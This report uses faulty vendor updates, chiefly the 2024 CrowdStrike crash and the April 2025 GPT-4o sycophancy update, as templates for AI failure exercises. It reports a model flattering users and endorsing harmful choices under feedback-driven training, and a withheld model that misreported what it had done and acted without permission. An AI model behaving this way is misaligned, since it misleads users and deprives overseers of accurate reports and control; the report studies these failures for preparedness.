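# Faulty vendor updates as templates for AI failure scenarios

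## What is a faulty vendor update, and why base exercises on one?

A vendor update is a change that a supplier makes to a product its customers already use. The supplier may change the product's code, configuration or data or, if the product contains an AI model, the model or its instructions. An update is faulty when it stops the product working or makes it work worse. Customers usually do nothing to trigger the update, and often do not know that it has happened.

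Organisations that rely on AI need to practise for AI failures, but they have few past ones to base exercises on. Faulty vendor updates are a partial substitute. They have happened many times, AI services receive updates in much the same way as other software, and vendors often publish post-incident reports covering the causes, timeline and remedies.

This report refers to two cases throughout. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration update to the program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Millions of Windows machines crashed around the world, according to the software-security firm ReversingLabs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the error in *Expanding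 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### Why vendors change products from a distance

Security fixes are the most pressing reason. Once a vendor releases one, attackers can study it to find the weakness it closes, then target customers who have not yet installed it, according to *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software makers by the American agencies CISA and the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC). ACSC (2024) pointed to the effects of the CrowdStrike outage when it announced the guide. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other organisations' websites, faces the same pressure. It constantly updates the AI models that detect automated visitors because the people behind those visitors keep adapting, according to its *Code Orange* (2025).

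Updates are also convenient for a vendor that runs the product on its own servers, because it can change the product for everyone without touching any customer's computer. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* reports that the company makes up to 70 launches in some weeks. A hosted AI model is easy to change in this way because it runs on the provider's servers and customers reach it over the network. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

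Frequent changes cause frequent outages. In Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of internal reports from 2010 to 2017, new code triggered 37 per cent of outages, new configuration 31 per cent and hardware 2 per cent. The figures are old and come from one unusually automated company, so the exact shares will not apply to a hospital or a bank.

### What a vendor can change

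Code is the program itself. Changing it is slow, because programmers review and test each alteration before release.

Configuration is the data or settings that the program reads as it runs. CrowdStrike delivers both code and configuration. Its sensor releases contain the code for the sensor, the program on the customer's machine, and the AI models that run inside it. Between releases, the company sends channel files, which hold the current rules for what the sensor should detect or block. Salesforce's *Configuring it all out* distinguishes static configuration, which takes effect only after a restart or a fresh installation, from dynamic configuration, which can change at any moment. That speed makes dynamic settings both attractive and risky. According to Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a single setting can transform what a system does, yet configuration is often untested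 or kept where it can't be tested. At the time of its two large outages in late 2025, Cloudflare sent new code to its own employees first and then to a growing share of customers, but it sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds.

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trains it on more examples of good answers, then has it write responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. No single weight represents "agree with the user". Engineers can find what changed between two versions of a program by comparing them line by line, but the practical way to find what changed between two sets of weights is to question the model and study its answers.

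A system prompt is text in ordinary language that the vendor puts before every conversation. It takes minutes to rewrite. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic added a sentence to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the model keep its answers short. Code quality fell, and Anthropic removed the sentence four days later, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

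The harness is the software around a model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and reasoning effort (roughly, how long the model works on a problem before answering). The system prompt reaches the model through the harness, but the two need separate names because a vendor can change one without the other. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent. Programmers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change. The software developer Simon Willison made the same distinction in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), writing that the faults were in the harness, not the models. A customer who asks only whether the model has changed could therefore be told truthfully that it hasn't, even while the service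 is getting worse.

### How vendors limit the damage

Suppose a company supplies the software for a supermarket chain's 1,000 tills and has rewritten the part that calculates discounts. It could send the new version to every till overnight, or it could use a staged rollout. In a staged rollout, it updates 50 tills and checks them, updates 300 and checks again, and only then updates the rest.

The first 50 tills are the canary group, named after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame a canary sooner than a person. The arithmetic in Google's *Canarying Releases* shows the benefit. If the new version causes one sale in five to fail, the chain loses 20 per cent of its sales when every till runs it, but only 1 per cent when 5 per cent of the tills do, assuming all tills are equally busy. Engineers call the extent of such damage, counted in systems, users and functions, the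 blast radius. A small loss is easy to overlook in the chain's overall figures, so the vendor has to compare the 50 tills with the other 950.

A feature flag is a switch inside the software. The vendor installs the new discount code on all the tills with the switch off, then turns it on for chosen shops. arc42's *Canary deployment* describes this as controlling a release by user or group within one running version. If something goes wrong, the vendor can turn the code off almost immediately. But a vendor that turns it on for every shop at the same time loses the protection of a staged rollout.

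Rollback means returning the tills to the previous version. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise vendors to write down the steps in advance, and to consider a way to stop a rollout part-way in an emergency. A till can be rolled back over the network only if it can still start and receive instructions; otherwise, somebody has to go to the shop.

### Loud failures, behavioural regressions and outages

A till that freezes mid-sale is a loud failure, because the cashier notices at once and calls for help. Now suppose the rewritten code leaves the discount off one receipt in ten. Every sale goes through, no error message appears, and the canary tills look as healthy as the rest. This is a behavioural regression, a change after which a service still responds but works less well.

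Regressions are hard to stop because a staged rollout catches only what the vendor has thought to measure. OpenAI tried the new GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first could hardly tell them from the usual variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

In a plain outage, a service is unavailable but the till itself is unchanged. If the link to the card company goes down, the shop takes cash until the link comes back. A faulty update changes the till, so a frozen till may stay frozen even after the vendor withdraws the update. With the missing discounts, there is no obvious point at which staff would think to switch to a fallback.

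The same event can fall into different categories for different people. During Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. Cloudflare experienced a loud failure caused by its own configuration change, while a retailer whose site was down experienced an outage with no visible cause. Whoever writes an exercise has to decide early which of these positions the participants are in.

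Three measures describe how long a fault lasts, all counted from when it starts. For the missing discounts, they might be as follows.

| When | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The faulty update goes live | All three clocks start |
| Monday afternoon | Shoppers complain; the vendor blames cashiers | None yet |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The vendor recognises the fault | Time to detection: 2 days |
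| Thursday, 9 a.m. | The last till returns to the old version | Time to reversal: 3 days |
| Monday, three weeks after the update | The last overcharged shopper gets a refund | Time to repair: 21 days |

Detection requires the responsible party to recognise the fault, so Monday's complaints do not count as detection. Reversal can occasionally come before detection. For example, Cloudflare's release system for code can withdraw a failing version before any person has looked at it. Repair is the measure most likely to lack an end date. OpenAI's dates for GPT-4o give about three days to detection and about five to reversal, but the company named no date by which anyone had corrected the effects of bad advice.

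### What an exercise is

The standard American definitions of exercises and tests come from *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, which Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a tabletop exercise, people with duties under an emergency plan meet in a room. A facilitator describes an incident, asks what they would do, and keeps the discussion on the plan. The exercise typically lasts two to eight hours, and nobody touches any equipment. In a functional exercise, the same people carry out their duties in a simulated setting. Grance and colleagues use the word "test" only for systems, such as when an engineer cuts the power to a server and checks whether the backup takes over.

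An inject is a piece of information that participants receive at a set moment and must respond to. One example in the guide is a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. The designer decides beforehand when and how each inject arrives, who receives it and who appears to have sent it. In the tills scenario, the head of customer service might get an email at 10.40 with three photographed receipts and no explanation.

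In software engineering, a "stress test" means running a component under varied or extreme conditions, as CrowdStrike does with the templates behind its detection rules. In finance, it means that a regulator sets out a severe hypothetical event and examines how banks would withstand it. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes a scenario that combined a breakdown in trade with soaring inflation and a collapse in output.

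The Bank of England also runs operational stress tests, which examine whether firms can keep services going and restore them. The 2027 round will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An industry group rehearsed the disruption of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the financial authorities scheduled another exercise for December on simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. These plans focus mainly on cyber attacks. Banks would face a different problem if a supplier quietly degraded a model they depend on, because there would be no attacker to look for.

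### Why borrow from real cases

Using a documented case is practical because the designer has less to invent. The mechanism is known, so the facilitator can answer technical questions without improvising. The timings are also known, so the designer can use them to decide how long participants should wait before the vendor admits anything. This fits the advice of Grance and colleagues, who favour short scenarios about problems that participants are likely to meet, since people tend to spend the session picking apart a long and elaborate one. CISA, the FBI and ACSC recommend a similar practice to vendors, a "pre-mortem" in which a team imagines how a release might fail and draws on reviews of earlier failures.

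A real case is also harder to dismiss as far-fetched. OpenAI has acknowledged in print that it put a new model through automated evaluations, expert testing and a user trial, heard from some of its testers that the model felt slightly off, and released it anyway to very large numbers of people. If an exercise presented the same events as fiction, a sceptical manager might well object that no serious vendor would do that.

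The main worry is that an exercise of this kind rehearses only the last failure. Cloudflare had two outages 17 days apart, with different triggers. In November 2025 the trigger was an automatic update to the system that detects bots. In December it was a change to a security tool, which engineers made in a hurry to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a widely used software framework. A team would have been better prepared for the second outage if it had drilled for the pattern behind both, a configuration change that reaches every server before anyone has watched it run on a few, rather than for a bad bot-detection file. So the designer should keep the mechanism of the old case and change the details. This helps only where the next failure shares a mechanism with an earlier one, and some AI failures may not.

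## What happened in the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024?

On Friday 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers around the world a new version of a configuration file called Channel File 291. The file contained a rule that required the company's sensor to examine 21 pieces of information about certain events, but the sensor had only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27.

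The rule was new that day, but the mismatch behind it had existed for nearly five months and had caused no trouble in a series of tests and four earlier releases.

### The missing 21st value

In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike traced the fault to version 7.11 of its sensor, which became available to customers on 28 February 2024. This version added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A template built into the sensor's code fixed which fields (details of an event) the sensor could examine. CrowdStrike later wrote rules, delivered in Channel File 291, that set out what to look for in each field, either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything.

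The file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the code that gathered the details supplied values for only 20. This made no difference as long as every rule had a wildcard in field 21, because a wildcard accepts any value and the sensor did not need to read it. All the rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April had one. On 19 July it released two more rules, and one of them had a specific pattern in field 21.

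The next time Windows notified the sensor of a named-pipe event, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st value from a list that held only 20. Each entry in the list was the memory address of a piece of text, so the sensor treated whatever came after the 20th entry in memory as another address. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, this was a number that did not correspond to any valid address. The code checked only that the number wasn't zero, the usual sign of an empty entry, and then tried to read from that address.

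Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. It ranked sixth on a 2024 list of common software weaknesses from MITRE, an American research organisation, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). This error usually closes only the program where it occurs. But CrowdStrike's driver runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole machine and shows a blue error screen. The driver also loads early each time the computer starts, so many machines crashed again when people restarted them.

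The update contained a rule about a piece of data that the sensor did not supply. CrowdStrike's two-page *Executive Summary* (2024) states that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which is easy to misread as meaning that the update carried an extra piece of data.

Microsoft checked part of this account against crash records from its own customers. In *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), it reported the same kind of faulty read in the same driver and found that the driver had read Channel File 291. Microsoft did not try to establish how the file's contents led to the crash, so the explanation about 20 and 21 fields comes from CrowdStrike alone. The memory record CrowdStrike published fits that explanation, showing 20 good addresses followed by a bad one.

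The sensor's AI models played no part, since channel files do not carry them.

### Why every check passed

CrowdStrike had tested the template at length, but it had never run this update's rule in a working sensor.

CrowdStrike could first have caught the mismatch when it compiled the sensor's source code into a finished program. No step in that process compared the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of values in the code. Engineers wrote such a check on the day of the crash and found no other template with a mismatch.

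During development, CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on every version of Windows it supports. The test data was chosen by hand and had a wildcard in field 21 every time. The tests checked only that the right data reached the template and that the template produced the right alerts, and it passed both checks.

Each new version of the sensor also goes through Microsoft's certification programme. Those tests use the channel files current at the time, so they could not cover a rule that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

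On 5 March the template passed a stress test. Engineers gave it a rule that matched every possible value in its fields, to see how the load would affect a computer. This was a sensible way to check for overload, but the test could not reveal a missing value because the rule accepted anything.

CrowdStrike released the first real rule the same day and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company listed this record among its reasons for trusting the July rules. The record was weak evidence, because none of the four rules had used field 21.

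The last check before release was the Content Validator, a program that compares each channel file with the definitions file. The new rule passed because it used 21 fields and the definitions file listed 21, but that file's description of the sensor was wrong.

Loading the rule into one sensor on one Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike did this with the first rule for each new template but not with later ones. The sensor also lacked a bounds check, a line of code that checks that a requested position is within the list before reading it. CrowdStrike had designed the sensor to cope with faulty content, but Windows does not let a program catch this type of error and keep running. The company added the bounds check on 25 July.

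A staged rollout would have limited the number of machines that crashed, though it would not have prevented the fault. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither arrangement covered channel files, which went to everyone at once until CrowdStrike changed its procedure after the crash.

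### The 78 minutes

According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Only Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of the sensor and were online to receive the file during that period were at risk.

The release came in the early afternoon in Sydney, just after 5 a.m. in London and just after midnight in New York. It was still Thursday evening in Seattle, which is presumably why Microsoft, which is based nearby, dates the release to 18 July.

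ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in eastern North Carolina, published its own timeline of the night in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025), showing when its staff learned of the problem. Converted to UTC, the two companies' times fit together as follows.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
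| 05:30 | ECU Health receives its first reports of blue screens |
| 05:38 | The reports reach its IT staff |
| 07:40 | The IT executive on call hears of the problem, followed by operational leaders |
| 08:45 | An email tells IT staff that the cause is the CrowdStrike update |
| 09:30 | A command centre for the whole group opens |
| 12:20 | An email advises all staff with blue screens to restart their computers twice |
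| 16:29 | The group warns staff about scammers posing as IT workers |

CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the file by the time anyone at ECU Health reported a problem. Withdrawing it did little for machines that had crashed, because the bad file was still on their disks. CrowdStrike distributed the faulty file for 78 minutes, but reversing the fault took much longer.

The time of day also affected the damage. ECU Health's electronic patient records stayed available throughout, partly because few people were using them at midnight and some of the servers that deliver them were not in use. An exercise that set the same fault at 10 a.m. would be harder for participants and just as realistic.

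### How many machines, and how much money

*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which Microsoft published the day after the crash, estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. Microsoft did not explain how it arrived at the number. A week later it noted that it collects only a sample of crash reports, and only from customers who agree to share them, so the estimate can't be a simple count of reports and is best treated as approximate.

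The effect was out of proportion to that 1 per cent because CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations. According to Fortune (2024), the company had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. At ECU Health, about 60 per cent of roughly 14,500 endpoints crashed.

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, produced the most detailed estimate of the financial cost. In *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), it estimated that Fortune 500 companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft because of its part in the event. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that these direct losses are lost revenue and extra expenses.

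Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology businesses for reported service interruptions. Starting from this data, it concluded that the crash had disrupted 124 of the 499 companies, including every airline and roughly 75 per cent of the top healthcare organisations and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). It then used its own financial model to estimate losses in each sector. Healthcare companies had the largest estimated total, $1.94 billion. Airlines had the largest loss per company, at $143 million, compared with $6 million for manufacturers, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024).

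Parametrix published the estimate five days after the crash, before companies had worked out their own losses, and it has a commercial interest in outages looking expensive. But the estimate left out smaller companies, foreign companies and losses at businesses that depended on the companies it counted, so the worldwide cost was probably higher. According to Parametrix's monitoring, about 700 technology companies reported interruptions on 19 July, compared with 300 on a normal working day, but some earlier outages had produced more than 1,000 reports.

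United Airlines put its covered loss from the crash at $113.7 million in a lawsuit it filed in July 2026, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). The airline says it cancelled more than 1,600 flights, about 12 per cent of its schedule, and that more than 200,000 passengers were stranded. Its loss is of the same order as Parametrix's average for airlines, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because United counted the losses it believes its insurance covers.

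Several firms, including the cyber risk analysis company CyberCube and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, also estimated how much insurers would have to pay. Carrier Management (2024) reported another estimate, by the insurer Coalition, which used its own model of cyber losses.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
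| Parametrix | The insured part of those losses | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses under standalone cyber policies | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Coalition | Losses in its own cyber model | $270 million to $960 million |

Parametrix estimated insured losses by assuming that insurance covers 10 to 20 per cent of such losses, the usual range in past studies. The share is low for two reasons. Large companies agree to bear the first part of any loss themselves, which for United was $50 million. Many policies also cover interrupted business only after a waiting period of four to 12 hours, and many organisations had dealt with the problem by then, according to Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike outage*. A year later, people in the cyber insurance industry described the financial effects as negligible,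 Insurance Insider US reported, but they were not negligible for the airlines. Anyone who quotes a loss figure in an exercise should therefore specify whose loss it is.

### What happened in hospitals

Researchers measured the effects on hospitals more directly because they were already monitoring them. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks by checking from outside whether hospitals' internet services respond. They compared the day of the crash with the two weeks before and the two weeks after at 2,232 American hospitals, all in organisations that use patient-record software from the company Epic.

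They looked for disruptions in two ways. Every three hours, they scanned each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. They recorded a disruption when the count differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the connection points through which record systems exchange data with other software, and noted which failed to respond.

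Of the 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 per cent) showed a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the connection points alone 206, and both methods 93. The contrast with ordinary days is clearest in the connection-point data, which recorded 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day beforehand and 10 to 11 a day afterwards. Most of the disruptions that the address scans found ended within six hours, but about 8 per cent lasted more than two days.

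Four of the researchers then tried to identify 1,098 affected services, for example by visiting their web addresses and reading the code of the pages. They judged that 239 (22 per cent) related directly to patients, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading patient records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half, were either irrelevant to care, like donation pages, or impossible to identify.

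Tully and colleagues measured whether hospital services responded to outside connections. They did not ask clinicians whether they had found workarounds or measure harm to patients, so their results do not show that a third of American hospitals could not treat patients properly. The disruptions coincided with the update, but the study did not confirm the cause at each hospital. The sample was also limited to hospitals using Epic, and services hosted in the cloud or behind firewalls were harder to detect.

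The method could also miss problems. At ECU Health, thousands of computers crashed while the record system kept running, so an outside scan of that system might have found nothing wrong even though staff at many desks could not open a record.

Accounts from individual hospitals describe some effects that the scans could not detect. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all its non-urgent operations and appointments that day, according to Advisory Board's *How Friday's CrowdStrike outage impacted healthcare providers* (2024). At a University of Louisville mental health clinic, every computer was down and staff wrote everything on paper. St Joseph's Health said the crash had affected its computers but patient care had not suffered.

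### An obvious symptom with an unclear cause

The failure was immediately obvious because thousands of people saw a blue screen at the same time. Finding the cause took longer. At ECU Health, three and a quarter hours passed between the first report and the email that named CrowdStrike. The group was partly responsible for this delay. Its senior IT staff heard nothing for the first two hours, which Dennis and colleagues call a missed opportunity.

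The first clues were also misleading. The blue screen is a Windows error screen, so Microsoft was an obvious suspect, and the company said in a blog post the next day that this was not a Microsoft incident. A separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the central United States on 18 July added to the confusion.

Some ECU Health staff feared a cyberattack after reading social media, but the American Hospital Association told hospitals the same day, in *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), that the cause was a faulty update. B.J. Moore, the chief information officer of the hospital group Providence, found the crash harder to handle than some attacks. Moore told reporters that an attack sets off alerts and staff can start to contain it. This time "none of our warning systems would catch it", and Providence did not know that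 the trouble had come from CrowdStrike, whose software normally watched for danger.

Windows saves a record when it crashes, and running a standard command in Microsoft's debugging software on that record identifies CrowdStrike's driver as the source. An engineer who could retrieve the record from a crashed computer therefore had a strong lead almost at once. A nurse looking at the screen had no such lead, nor did a doctor whose own computer worked but whose test results were late because the crash had hit Labcorp, a laboratory company.

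The diagnosis mattered because it changed what people should do. Staff who suspect an attack may disconnect their machines from the network to stop it spreading. In this case, disconnecting would have cut the machines off from the corrected file, which many of ECU Health's computers received after a restart.

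## What happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. OpenAI recognised the problem on Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

ChatGPT kept working after the update, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers with a blue screen. Both updates had passed the checks their makers relied on.

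### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI starts an update with a base model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. OpenAI then trains the model on good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on scores for the model's own answers (reinforcement learning).

The scores come from several sources, which OpenAI calls reward signals. These signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals and their relative weights determine what the model learns.

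The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people can rate an answer before they have acted on it, and they sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback of this kind.

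A simplified example shows how a new signal can change the outcome. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. The existing signals score a candid answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 4. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on existing signals | Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
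|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 30% | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 6.2 | 7.0 |

In the last row, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer. The middle row is the more awkward one for a tester. The candid answer still wins, so the change looks safe, but the next change starts from a smaller margin. (OpenAI has not given its real weights, and its signals are surely more complicated than two marks out of ten.)

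OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

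OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely contributor but not a proven cause. Its effect was also foreseeable, because researchers at Anthropic had found in 2022 that training on human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

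### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI began with offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that it gives a model before any user sees it. They covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

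Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they tested mainly for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, rather than harm to someone like a lonely person asking for encouragement. They also covered some high-stakes questions, including ones about suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

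Expert testers came closest to catching the fault. These experienced staff know the Model Spec well and talk to each new model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some reported that the model felt slightly off.

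OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new model.

The A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test counted thumbs-ups and training had already rewarded the model for the kind of answer that earns them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. CrowdStrike's Content Validator had a similar weakness, because it checked the new rule against a list of fields that was itself wrong.

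OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update when its metrics were good but some testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. It launched, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, since a tester may well find something slightly off about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI did not report how often that happens. A team that releases AI products could practise this decision in an exercise that gives participants a page of favourable results and one tester's uneasy remark, then asks whether they would launch.

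### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI gave days but few times of day, so the chronology is less precise than CrowdStrike's.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI watches early usage and user feedback; by Sunday it recognises the fault |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
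| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer account |

OpenAI used two remedies because they worked at different speeds. It could change the system prompt quickly, but this left in place the weights that made the model prone to flattery, and the company claimed only that the change reduced much of the harm. The rollback replaced the model itself and took about a day, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

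The wording of the prompt change is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a commentary on OpenAI's first post, pointed to a system prompt instruction to try to match the user's "vibe". Willison chose to believe that OpenAI had removed this line as part of the fix, but the company had not confirmed it.

A regular user could therefore have used the old model on Wednesday, the flattering one on Saturday, the flattering one with new instructions early on Monday, and the old one again the following Wednesday. While OpenAI was switching versions, two colleagues who asked the same question could have got answers from different models. This would be a useful complication in an exercise, because staff who compared answers might conclude that one of them was exaggerating.

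Customers had little to help them connect the change in tone to an update. OpenAI had expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the update in advance. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

### What the flattery did

Screenshots posted by users are the best evidence of the model's behaviour. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Another user described an imaginary dilemma in which they sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT assured them that this was not wrong.

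Willison quoted a Reddit user whose business plan was to sell excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it.

When another user complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering, it praised them for their unusual self-awareness. Staff who suspect this kind of fault can't confirm or rule it out by asking the model, because an overly agreeable model may accept the criticism and keep flattering them. They need to compare its answers with another model's, or with answers they saved before the change.

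These examples show what the model could produce, but not how often it did so. People shared them because they were striking, and at least two users had made up the situation to see what ChatGPT would do. None of the examples shows anyone being harmed. Measuring the change would require asking both versions the same large set of ordinary questions and comparing the answers. OpenAI's accounts contain no such comparison.

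OpenAI also did not report how many people or conversations the update affected. Its first post mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure indicates the possible scale but not the number of people harmed, because some users would not have used GPT-4o that weekend and many would have asked about routine topics such as spreadsheets or recipes. People who get a flattering answer may have no reason to report it, and a rollback does not undo advice they have already followed.

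Even well-documented harm would be hard to trace to this update. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* describes a Rolling Stone report about people whose relatives believed they had "awakened" ChatGPT, which supported the relatives' religious delusions. Some of those cases began before the update, so sycophancy in earlier versions, or something else, may have contributed.

OpenAI accepted that the behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

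### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main promise in its longer account was to treat bad behaviour (hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems) as a reason to block a launch. The company also committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' judgement even when an A/B test looked good. This policy would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had taken its testers' unease seriously enough.

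OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

By late 2026, some of these changes were visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two existing models, includes tests of mental health conversations, hallucination and deception. OpenAI published no such report when it launched the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a more powerful model, has sections on deception and on mental health conversations with simulated users, but no heading in its health or alignment chapters mentions sycophancy. The company may test for it under another name.

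### The model OpenAI withheld in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming product Codex in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also proceed with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. These findings came from alignment tests, which examine how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want.

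The model was also better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. As in April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model that did well on some measures but raised concerns about its behavior. This time it held the model back, which is consistent with its promise.

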